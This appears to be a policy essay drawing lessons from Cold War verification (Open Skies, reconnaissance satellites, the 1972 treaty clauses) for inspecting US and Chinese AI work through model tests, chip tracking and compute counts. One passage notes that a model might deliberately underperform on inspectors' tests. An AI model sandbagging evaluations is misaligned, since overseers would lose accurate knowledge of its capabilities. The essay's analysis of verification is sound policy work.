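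MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that both countries should send senior officials and technical experts together to the dialogue they began planning in 2026. Judging by the 1958 conference, this may not be enough. Three of the five Soviet delegates were generals, who could presumably discuss bombers and missiles. The talks deadlocked because the two governments wanted different agreements, so better-matched delegations with the same instructions would probably have failed too.

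The comparison has other limits. In 1958 both sides named a specific danger and proposed ways for observers to guard against it, so they had something definite to disagree about. The 2024 meeting was an exchange of views about AI, and neither government has said that it proposed inspecting the other's laboratories. MacCarthy and Schonander are American commentators arguing for narrow technical talks, which may be why they treat trade as a distraction. A Chinese official might well consider American chip restrictions part of the subject, as Kuznetsov considered American bases part of the problem of surprise attack.

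The two meetings also had different sequels. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander do not claim that the Geneva talks led to this, and they point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The declaration required no proof from either side, so it did not address the problem of inspection.

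## Open Skies, from the 1955 proposal to the 1992 treaty

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, President Eisenhower proposed aerial photography of whole countries as a first step. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Each would then let the other's aircraft photograph its territory and take home as many pictures as they liked. The plan put no limit on weapons. Eisenhower admitted that his government knew of no inspection method that could confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons, but he said the two countries could begin the exchange at once. In 1958, the Soviet delegates wanted to leave aerial photography of whole countries until the last stage of disarmament.

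The blueprints would have listed bases and forces, without explaining how the weapons worked. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that, a week later, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser Harold Stassen wanted to make clear that the plan did not include the design of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower said that of course it did not.

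### Why Washington made the offer

Eisenhower got the idea from Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, who had gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) credits Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with suggesting it there, after he heard it discussed at a meeting on arms control. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen* instead says Stassen was largely responsible for drafting the proposal. Both accounts may be partly right, since several departments had been considering aerial inspection before the summit.

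According to Boulden, the Quantico panel believed that the United States was ahead in most areas of military power but might lose its lead within five years. The panel wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. A refusal to let inspectors in would also have been useful, because the United States could then have started a large programme of military spending to stay ahead.

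Secretary of State Dulles was at first unhappy with Rockefeller's part in this. Nine days before the offer, he told Rockefeller privately that the President should not be getting such advice from outside the State Department (Dulles, 1955, *Memorandum of a Conversation*). By 20 July he supported the offer. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles (1955) wrote that it might deprive the Soviet Union of the propaganda advantage of its slogan "ban the bomb", and that military advisers agreed the United States would learn more from the flights than the Soviet Union would. He also insisted that nobody in Washington should hint that the offer had been planned.

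Eisenhower probably still meant what he proposed. In the secret meeting a week later, Dulles said the plan could prevent nuclear war by making surprise attack impossible, and he urged his colleagues not to treat it as a propaganda stunt. But Eisenhower's advisers had chosen an offer that would benefit the United States whether Moscow accepted or refused, and a Soviet leader who suspected this would have been right.

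### Why Khrushchev called it spying

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told the conference that the proposal seemed to have real merit. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen, who was present, called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said that the flights would only help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments of information it already had, and that they would leave armaments as they were and might even allow them to grow.

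Eisenhower tried to persuade the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, by saying that during the war Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. Both sides had a point, because a photograph of an airfield can calm a government that fears an attack and can also help one that is planning it. Americans could be just as suspicious. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs on the United States during their "peaceful" flights.

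Moscow's later objections seemed to conflict. In August, Bulganin said that photography would not work because both countries were so vast that they could hide anything. Two years later, the Soviet government complained that the pictures would reveal its most important industrial and communications centres. Both objections could be true if the flights would have found factories and railway junctions, which cannot move, but missed deliberately hidden forces. The pictures would then have been more useful for choosing targets than for detecting preparations for an attack. The Soviet Union also had more secrecy to lose. According to an American government paper in the State Department's records, Open Skies could have given timely warning of an attack by conventional ground or sea forces, a narrower benefit than the one Dulles claimed.

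Washington then tried to make the offer smaller, but any zone harmless enough for both sides to accept was likely to contain too little to reassure either. In 1956 it proposed a trial zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles without sensitive installations. In 1957 Moscow suggested opening 7,129,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory in return for 7,063,000 of American territory. The areas were nearly equal, but the side with more bases and factories in its area would have revealed more. The two governments also disagreed about where to draw a zone in Europe. When the West offered the Arctic as a starting point, Moscow replied that flights over barren land would reveal nothing useful.

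In May 1958 ten of the eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for an Arctic inspection zone, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* argued around this time that the idea had "boomeranged", because the American commitment to it had given Moscow something to bargain with. The United States had been using the high-flying U-2 to photograph the Soviet Union without permission since 1956. The plane was already under development when Eisenhower made his offer in Geneva, but Boulden finds no evidence that he meant the offer as legal cover for its flights.

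### From Bush's revival to a treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989 and extended it to both sides' allies. When the two alliances met in Ottawa in February 1990, NATO wanted each country to fly its own aircraft and to share the results within its alliance as it saw fit. The Warsaw Pact wanted a common fleet, fewer flights, tighter limits on sensors and a common centre to process the pictures for everyone. The Soviet Union insisted that only Soviet aircraft fly over Soviet territory.

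The treaty that the countries signed in March 1992 is a compromise between the two sides. A member may fly over any part of another's territory in its own aircraft, unless the host insists on supplying one. The treaty limits the sensors that the aircraft may carry, and every member can obtain the pictures. The Soviet Union had broken up before the signing, so Russia, Ukraine and Belarus joined as separate states. The treaty came into force in 2002.

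### One flight under the treaty

The text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives each country a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. The active quota may not exceed the passive one. In the original list, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Turkey and Ukraine each had to accept 12 flights, Romania 6 and Portugal 2. Any two countries have the right to make the same number of flights over each other, and no country can use up another's whole quota. Spain, for example, has to accept four flights, of which no single country can make more than two, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

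The observing country gives notice of a flight at least 72 hours before its observers arrive. The notice goes to every member and gives the approximate length of the flight but not its route. The host has 24 hours to reply and say whether it will supply the aircraft. If the observers bring their own, its sensors stay covered on the way in, and the covers can be removed only from outside the aircraft. The host then inspects the aircraft. Either side can ask for a pass over a calibration target, a pattern on the ground that shows how much detail the sensors pick up.

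The observers hand over their route only after they reach the airfield. It may pass over any point in the country, including places closed to ordinary aircraft, though the plane may not circle or cross the same point twice. The host has four hours to accept the route or propose changes, for instance because of bad weather, but it may not use changes to put any place off limits. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the observers can go home without using up a flight. Otherwise they take off at least 24 hours after submitting the route, and they must finish within 96 hours of their arrival.

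| Sensor | Finest detail allowed |
|---|---|
| Optical and video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infra-red scanner | 50 centimetres |
| Radar | 3 metres |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but learns little about how the tank works. A camera captures finer detail from lower down, so each camera has a minimum height at which it may be used. The sensors must be commercially available to all members, and the aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals. The host puts two monitors and an interpreter on board, and usually one more monitor at each sensor station. If the aircraft belongs to the host, the observers place the same number of their own people on board alongside its crew.

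The film stays on the aircraft until the flight is over, and the crew may not transmit anything from the air. Representatives of both sides watch the film being sealed and later developed. Developing it takes up to three days in the host's country or up to ten in the observers'. Both countries keep a copy, and any other treaty member may request one.

The host gets its first notice of a flight at least four days before take-off, so the treaty could not warn of a missile launch. BITS (2018) points out that a day's notice of the route is enough for the host to alert its high-security sites and cover sensitive equipment. But anything left in the open remains visible, and an army gathering near a border is hard to conceal.

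### What the flights were worth

By the time the United States left in 2020, the treaty had 34 members, which had made more than 1,500 flights. Eight of them, including Finland, Sweden and the three Baltic states, had joined after the treaty came into force in 2002, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*.

The benefit was clearest for countries without satellites. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, argued in 1989 that European governments would have to rely on their own judgement when assuring their publics that others were keeping to arms agreements. A small country that depended on American satellite pictures would see only what Washington chose to show it. Under the treaty, it could send its own crew, join another country's flight, or request copies of the pictures from other countries' flights.

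The United States gained less from Open Skies because it already had good satellites. Bush argued that satellites do not give constant coverage. Aircraft can also fly below cloud and at a time the observers choose. Everyone knew what an Open Skies camera could do, so a government could show the pictures to an ally, or to the country it was accusing, without revealing how good its satellites were.

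### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the two withdrawals

In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Observers could still reach any part of it, but could no longer cover most of it in one flight. Russia said that a long Polish flight had disrupted civil aviation. The United States said that the treaty did not allow such a limit, and later imposed its own restrictions, including one on flights over Hawaii.

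The quarrel over Georgia concerned a clause that keeps aircraft ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and, because neither belonged to the treaty, barred observation flights within ten kilometres of their borders. Most other countries regard both regions as part of Georgia, which was a member. If they had accepted the restriction, they would have seemed to agree with Russia about the border. Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights in 2012.

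The treaty's commission for settling such disputes decides by consensus, so any member can block a ruling, including the country accused of breaking the rules.

On 21 May 2020, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty because of Russian violations. His government also accused Russia of using pictures from the flights to choose targets for precision weapons. Khrushchev had made the same complaint about the United States in 1955. Several European governments shared the concern about violations but regretted the decision because they still found the flights useful. Russia denied breaking the treaty. After the American withdrawal took effect in November, Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures to Washington and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. Unsatisfied with their answers, it left in December 2021, two months before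 it invaded Ukraine.

The other members kept the treaty in force after Russia left, but they lost the right to fly over the country most of them had joined to watch. The arrangement had worked for almost twenty years between governments that distrusted each other, but it broke down when relations became so bad that each side cared more about punishing the other's violations than about keeping its own access. This is a weakness in a measure against surprise attack, because governments most need reassurance when relations are at their worst.

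### An AI treaty on the same rules

The 2023 workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* cite Open Skies as a precedent for verification. If countries copied the Open Skies rules for an AI treaty, they would send teams to test models in each other's laboratories instead of crews to photograph airfields.

The main difference is that a visitor to an AI laboratory might learn how the system works as well as where the computers are. A photograph of a bomber on a runway helps an enemy find the bomber but does not teach him to build one. A new AI training method, however, may fit on a page, and anyone who copied the weights would have the system itself. Stassen could keep weapon designs out of the 1955 exchange without undermining it, because a bomber's location reveals a good deal about the danger it poses. An AI model's location reveals almost nothing about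 its danger, so inspectors would need much closer access to the model.

**Quotas** would limit how often a host had to take that risk. Open Skies based them loosely on territory, and an AI treaty might base them on the number of advanced chips. At one visit a year for every 500,000 chips, a country with five million would have to accept ten visits and a country with two million four. But the Open Skies rules limit a country's visits to any one host to half of its own quota or half of the host's, whichever is smaller, so each of these countries could visit the other only twice a year. If a laboratory made its most dangerous progress in a single month, the chance that at least one of two randomly timed visits fell in that month would be about 16 per cent. Rivals who mainly feared each other would need a higher quota, or a right to extra visits after a rumour.

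Advance notice of inspections would be a worse problem for an AI treaty than it was for Open Skies. An air force cannot hide a full airfield in a day, but a laboratory could stop a program in seconds and show inspectors an older model. Open Skies let observers fly over any point in the country, which partly prevented the host from choosing what they saw. An equivalent clause in an AI treaty would have to let inspectors choose which model to test, but they could choose only from the models they knew about. Records of chip use that the host could not alter after a visit was announced would help more than short notice.

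The host's right to supply the aircraft would carry over fairly well to AI. Visitors could bring their test questions and run them on the laboratory's own machines, so the weights never left the building. Like Open Skies observers flying in a host's aircraft, they would want to know that the host had not tampered with the equipment. They could check by using an open-weight model as a calibration target. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that researchers anywhere can already inspect and evaluate such models, so the visitors would know in advance roughly how well one should do. If it did much worse on the host's machines, something would be wrong with the set-up.

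The treaty's limits on instruments are its most attractive feature to copy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an even closer precedent for AI than the 30-centimetre camera. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that could distinguish the two by measuring neutrons. An AI test could similarly report only whether a model can complete a week of research work unaided, without showing inspectors the model's answers, which a rival could use to train its own model.

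According to the same paper, AI probably has nothing comparable yet. The neutron detector measured a physical quantity that experts on both sides could check, whereas no existing method gives conclusive evidence about a model that the whole field would accept. A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, or because its developers had trained it to. Finer tests would catch more of this but reveal more of the technology, and nobody yet knows what limit for AI would be equivalent to the 30-centimetre resolution limit in Open Skies. The post *total research transparency would be nice* describes a world with no such limit, where everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. That would make a hidden breakthrough far less likely, but would also give every rival the leader's methods.

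Mixed teams would let each side watch the other, but an inspector's memory can't be sealed the way film can. The visitors best able to judge a test are also best able to recognize and remember a valuable technique they see on a whiteboard. Open Skies let a country reject any individual on another's list of up to 400 inspectors. A laboratory with the same right would surely reject engineers from a competing company, and might end up with visitors who could not tell when it was deceiving them.

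Shared test results would help smaller countries as shared photographs did, since few of them can judge a foreign frontier model for themselves. Sharing results would also give A and B the same evidence to react to. Results that show only pass or fail are safe to send to thirty governments, but a detailed account of how a model works would probably leak. Russia's departure suggests that members should also agree in advance on what happens to old and new results when one of them leaves, a rule that Open Skies lacked.

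The Soviet objection of 1955 would apply even to a perfect copy of Open Skies for AI, because it would let each side watch the other's weapons grow without limiting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits as well. It would cap the compute used in training and track chips to verify compliance. A cap would give inspectors a definite threshold to check, and tracking chips exposes less of the technology than testing models does. These limits would also require much more from governments than transparency alone would. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a far more modest step for the American and Chinese dialogue, a limited exchange about new threats and ways of detecting dangerous capabilities. Neither side would have to open a laboratory, so neither would learn whether the other was hiding a breakthrough.

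## How satellite reconnaissance came to be tolerated

In 1955 the Soviet Union refused to let American aircraft photograph its territory. By the end of 1963 it had stopped objecting to American satellites that did the same thing, although no treaty allowed them. Two rivals that will not agree to inspect each other's AI laboratories might likewise come to tolerate being watched, so Moscow's reasons for giving way are relevant here.

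### From the U-2 to orbit

The United States had already tried other ways of observing the Soviet Union. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that some American maps of Soviet regions dated from Tsarist times, and that the KGB caught most of the agents the United States sent before it stopped sending them in 1954. The Air Force then released 516 balloons with cameras to drift across Soviet territory. It recovered 54, and only 34 of those had taken useful photographs.

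U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which began in 1956, were more successful. Soviet radar could track the plane but fighters could not reach it, and the Soviet government said little in public because a loud complaint would have revealed the weakness of its air defences. According to American Heritage, one of the first flights showed far fewer heavy bombers than expected and ended American talk of a "bomber gap". Fewer than twenty more overflights followed in the next four years, and Eisenhower personally approved each one.

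On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the USSR. The US government said it had lost a weather plane, and Khrushchev then produced the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Eisenhower publicly accepted responsibility. Khrushchev demanded an apology, a summit in Paris collapsed, and the flights over the Soviet heartland stopped.

Khrushchev, however, objected to aircraft. In Paris, according to War on the Rocks, he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that overflight without a pilot did not bother him. He had little room to object, because Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had crossed the United States several times in October 1957 without Moscow asking permission. Muszyński-Sulima argues that this gave Eisenhower the legal precedent he had failed to get from Open Skies. A satellite cannot steer around a country as an aircraft can, so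 any state that wanted its own satellites had to accept those of other states overhead.

The first American photographic satellite, Corona, dropped its film to earth in capsules. According to the encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy*, Corona failed 12 times before it worked in August 1960. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

### The objection fades

Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were less relaxed about reconnaissance satellites than Khrushchev had been in Paris. Their 1962 draft of principles for outer space called collecting intelligence by satellite over foreign states "incompatible with the objectives of mankind", according to a paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. They repeated this position in April and May 1963. In the legal dispute described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*,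 Washington claimed a right to know about preparations for war inside a closed society. Moscow answered that it would never start a war, so a system for watching it could only be meant for attacking it.

The Americans avoided a public confrontation over reconnaissance satellites. CSIS's *NSC Action 2454* (2019) describes American proposals on returning astronauts and paying for damage from falling spacecraft, which officials had worded carefully to avoid affecting the reconnaissance programme. CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* advised against any statement that others could later use as evidence of American aggressiveness or duplicity. In 1962 the Pentagon also stopped publicizing its military launches. This silence made it easier for Moscow to give way, because it never had to answer a public admission like Eisenhower's about the U-2. The Soviets could be discreet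 too. *The Partnership*, a NASA history, tells how the Soviet negotiator Anatoli Blagonravov briefly mentioned spy satellites during talks on cooperation in space. His American counterpart replied that he could discuss only technical matters, and Blagonravov did not raise the subject again.

In the autumn of 1963 the Soviet delegation dropped its demand, and the declaration on space law that the General Assembly adopted in December did not ban reconnaissance. The usual explanation, that Moscow now had reconnaissance satellites of its own, is probably right but incomplete, because the first successful one, a Zenit, flew in April 1962, before Moscow submitted its draft ban. The Zenit entered regular service only in 1964, so Soviet commanders may have needed time to see its value. Relations had also changed. According to a State Department document from mid-1963, the nuclear test-ban talks and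 Moscow's breach with China had improved the prospects for agreement on space law. By May 1964 Khrushchev was offering to show an American visitor photographs of US bases taken from space.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis later called the result a "reconnaissance satellite regime", and Gerald Steinberg's 1983 book *Satellite Reconnaissance* explains it as informal bargaining. Schelling had written in his 1960 essay on reciprocal measures that the two countries "may (or may not)" develop a tradition of leaving each other's reconnaissance satellites alone. He thought unwritten limits had to be simple and preferably all-or-nothing, because each side must recognize them from the other's behaviour. "No aircraft, but anything in orbit" is such a limit, whereas a rule that allowed satellites with poor cameras but forbade those with good ones would have needed a treaty.

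### The missile gap

The strongest evidence that satellites can reduce fear comes from the "missile gap", the American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. After the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957, American intelligence predicted a first force of up to ten by mid-1959. In August 1958 it concluded that the Soviets could have 100 some time in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by claiming that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The analysts based their estimates on what Soviet industry could build if it tried, not on a count of missiles in the field, and the U-2 had covered too little ground to show that the missiles weren't there.

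John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The Air Force argued for more, and the Army and Navy for only a few. By then Corona satellites had photographed the areas where bases were most likely, and analysts could see what a real missile base looked like. A new estimate in September lowered the figure to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests that even this was too high, and that the only operational base, at Plesetsk, had four launchers.

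Satellite reconnaissance reduced American fear. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". He added that the country had been building things it did not need and harbouring unnecessary fears. Muszyński-Sulima connects the earlier shortage of intelligence with some American officers' calls for preventive war around 1950, and credits satellites with making a less belligerent policy possible.

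Washington went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the missile gap that had justified a rapid expansion did not exist. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen of Kennedy's staff sketched a small surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear force, which now looked weak enough to destroy. Kennedy did not adopt the plan. But in Schelling's terms, the satellite photographs had reduced the American estimate of the danger and also increased the apparent gain from striking first.

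On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could by striking first. The following year Khrushchev began sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where he planned to place 40 launchers within range of the United States.

Historians disagree about whether the exposure of Khrushchev's missile bluff led him to deploy missiles in Cuba. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued in the 1960s that the bluff had failed and that the deployment was a quick and cheap way to make up for it. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but he also mentioned equalizing the balance of power. Gaddis, writing in 1997 after some Soviet archives had opened, put saving the Cuban revolution first. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow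 (1999) gave more weight to the missile balance and Berlin, because Khrushchev could have deterred an invasion without long-range missiles.

The motives are compatible, and Khrushchev may have had both, which would have given him more reason to run the risk. But he had always known how few missiles he had, so he learned nothing from the photographs themselves. He learned from Gilpatric that the Americans knew too, and that his allies and China now would as well. If this exposure provoked him, using the same photographs more quietly might have done less harm.

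### The clauses of 1972

The two countries wrote the arrangement down when they agreed to limit their missiles. On 26 May 1972 they signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which restricted missile defences, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement contain the same three promises:

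- Each side will use the national technical means at its disposal to check compliance, in keeping with international law.
- Neither will interfere with the other's national technical means.
- Neither will use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

Under the third promise, neither side had to change how it already built or overhauled weapons. A shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep it, but neither side could put up a new roof to hide submarines from satellites. The American delegation specifically said it would hold Moscow to the promise when submarines were being fitted out or berthed. Under both texts, doubtful cases went to a joint commission, which could also discuss unintended interference. Neither text mentioned satellites, and the United States did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space until 1978.

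Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, say the treaty set the precedent of openly accepting this kind of checking and forbidding interference with it. The checking worked partly because the negotiators set limits on things that a satellite could see. They limited launchers, which on land were mostly concrete silos, and left out missiles in storage. They allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. When American analysts found a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, far inside Siberia, its position was enough to accuse Moscow of breaking the treaty. Moscow said that the radar tracked objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

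The limits tended to leave out whatever satellites could not see. The United States wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused and the agreement did not cover them. Silo size was visible, but it was a loose stand-in for the size of the missile inside. The two sides agreed that modernization could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, but a silo that is 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has 52 per cent more volume. The Soviet Union soon put a much heavier missile, the SS-19, into rebuilt silos. Both countries also fitted several warheads to each missile, which the agreement did not restrict. Neither change altered the number of silos visible to satellites.

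The Space Review notes that by the early 1970s some Americans overestimated what satellites could verify, while the people who built and operated them worried about their limits. The clauses still lasted longer than much of the distrust around them. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* says they helped to calm nerves and slow arms races for decades. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. New START, the last US-Russian treaty with a similar clause, expired in February 2026. The two countries had photographed each other from orbit for a decade before they agreed to any such clause, and their satellites can keep operating without one.

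### Do satellites prevent wars?

One superpower rivalry is not enough to show whether satellites kept the peace. In *Spying from Space*, the political scientists Early and Gartzke (2021) compared how often pairs of states became involved in military disputes with high casualties between 1950 and 2010, depending on whether neither, one or both had reconnaissance satellites. Serious disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest if both had them. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they say that the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

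One explanation is that satellites, unlike most other means of spying, remain useful after the target learns about them. A government can arrest a spy it finds in its ministry or repair the flaw that let hackers into its network, but it can do little to stop a satellite from seeing an army gather. The attacker therefore expects to lose surprise, and the defender has less reason to strike first out of fear. Advantages that survive being revealed are also easier to bargain over. A state that secretly knows of a hole in its rival's defences cannot use it as a threat without giving the rival a chance to close it, so the secret is more useful in a war than in a negotiation.

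The study is the best general evidence available that visibility reduces conflict, but it is observational. States with satellites are rich and technically advanced, and may have avoided war for other reasons. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had nuclear weapons before they had reconnaissance satellites, so the effects of the two are hard to separate for these early owners. If satellites prevent war by making surprise attacks harder, their effect should be weaker before the end of 1976, when American satellites began sending pictures down almost at once. Film from the earlier Corona satellites took days or weeks to reach analysts, and in August 1968 pictures of the Soviet build-up around Czechoslovakia arrived after the invasion had begun.

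Ukraine was a hard case for the theory. In January 2022 the same researchers wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not surprise Ukraine, and that the size of the invasion needed without surprise might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also warned that satellites show what a government is doing but not why. Russia invaded the next month, in full view of commercial satellites. Losing surprise will not stop an attacker who thinks he can win without it. But one war does not refute a finding about averages, and Gartzke and Early pointed out afterwards that the satellite images were helping Ukraine prepare its defences.

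The stabilizing account also leaves out how armies used the satellites. According to the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), a summary of work by the historian Aaron Bateman, American reconnaissance satellites were part of a Pentagon effort to gain a military edge through technology, and this helped drive the space arms competition of the late Cold War. Schelling had warned in 1960 that a friendly warning satellite might look a year later like a targeting aid for a surprise attack.

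### What rivals might tolerate in AI

Three conditions help to explain why Moscow and Washington accepted reconnaissance satellites. Both could use them, and neither could easily stop the other from doing so, at least without inviting attacks on its own satellites. The pictures also revealed the numbers and locations of weapons more than their designs. Corona, for example, could show a missile base but few technical details.

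The second condition changed over time. Both countries developed weapons against satellites in the 1960s, and War on the Rocks describes American officials as torn between keeping space safe for reconnaissance and being able to shoot down Soviet spacecraft. By then each side had too much to lose by attacking the other's satellites. The U-2 met the third condition about as well as Corona did, but only one side flew such planes over the other, and the flights ended once the Soviet Union could shoot one down.

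Four ways of watching a rival's AI work meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Can both sides do it? | Can the target stop it? | Does it reveal designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographing data centres from orbit** | Yes | Not easily | No |
| **Tracking chips** | Mostly the United States | Yes, by using its own chips | No |
| **Testing released models** | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Cyber-espionage** | Yes | Often, once discovered | Yes |

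States already tolerate satellite photography, including of data centres, but the photographs show little of the work inside. In 1961 the United States could largely judge the missile threat it faced by counting launchers, because each missile needed a launcher and each launcher held one missile. An AI data centre is more like a missile silo of the 1970s, whose contents could become far more dangerous without any change visible from above.

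Chip tracking is lopsided because American companies design most of the advanced chips that both countries want. China has already shown that it objects. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking functions for exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned the chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips allowed hidden access. China's reaction resembles Moscow's complaint about the U-2 more than Moscow's later silence about satellites. Tracking would probably become acceptable only if it covered chips used in the United States in the same way.

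A state can test a released model without breaking into anything, which should make such testing easy to tolerate. American developers can refuse Chinese customers, but a determined tester can usually find an account elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. However, a developer cannot easily tell an intelligence analyst from a competitor who is distilling its model, and has good reason to block both.

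Hackers could learn far more than satellites can show, including how capable an unreleased system is, but they could also steal the weights or sabotage the training. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain, but the agreement did not cover spying for national security. That distinction is hard to apply to a frontier laboratory, because its most valuable trade secret is also what a foreign defence ministry most wants to know about. AI Frontiers considers it an open question whether either country would accept the other's espionage for the sake of stability. The history of satellites suggests that neither would accept espionage it detected.

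### A rule against interference and concealment

If the United States and China copied the 1972 clauses, they would promise not to blind each other's satellites with lasers, jam their signals or hack the stations that receive their pictures. They could extend the promise to the commercial companies that sell satellite pictures. The promise could not cover hackers inside an AI laboratory's network, because a state forbidden to interfere with the hackers would have to leave its model weights unguarded.

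The promise against concealment would forbid disguising a data centre as a warehouse, hiding its cooling equipment or falsifying records of where chips had gone. As in 1972, normal practices would have to be exempt, because data centres have roofs and laboratories encrypt their files to keep out criminals as well as foreign governments. An exemption limited to current practices would be harder to apply to a laboratory than to a shipyard, since a laboratory that tightened its security after the signing could truthfully say that it was protecting itself against theft. A joint commission could deal with some doubtful cases. If A saw a large new substation in a desert, it could ask what the power was for, and B could choose to explain before A's analysts assumed something worse.

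The 1972 promises protected the checking of particular limits, and without something to check, it is unclear what counts as concealment. As a modest substitute for limits, each state might declare every AI site that draws more than 100 megawatts, and the other would look for undeclared sites. A state could then build five 90-megawatt sites, connect them, and have 450 megawatts of undeclared computing without breaking the rule. The rule could count linked sites as one, but the link might be a buried cable that no satellite can see.

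## Showing AI progress to a rival without handing it over

A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is. To find out what happens inside, a rival needs a spy or the owner's consent. Under the ideal arrangement described by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, one party can see that another is following agreed rules while both keep their most important secrets.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to check both that B described its declared computing accurately and that B did no other large-scale computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

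### Declaring the chips

B could start by giving A a list of its AI chips and the buildings that hold them. Using existing technology, A would check the list against manufacturers' records and satellite images, then send inspectors to count the chips. This would show A how much computing power B has and almost nothing about B's methods, but the list would also tell a saboteur where the chips are.

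*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would add reports required by law, records of power consumption, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Outside monitored facilities, it would forbid any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Inspectors can turn a chip count into an estimate of compute by multiplying. Suppose B has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

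100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If B hides 5 per cent of this work, it hides about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. B's 5,000 hidden chips would pass the upper limit in six days, while 16 chips would need about five years.

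The same calculation shows how accurate a national count would have to be. If a country has five million such chips and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 50,000 could do 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of work in 90 days. A former American executive order required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a count that found 99 per cent of the chips could still miss a project above the reporting threshold.

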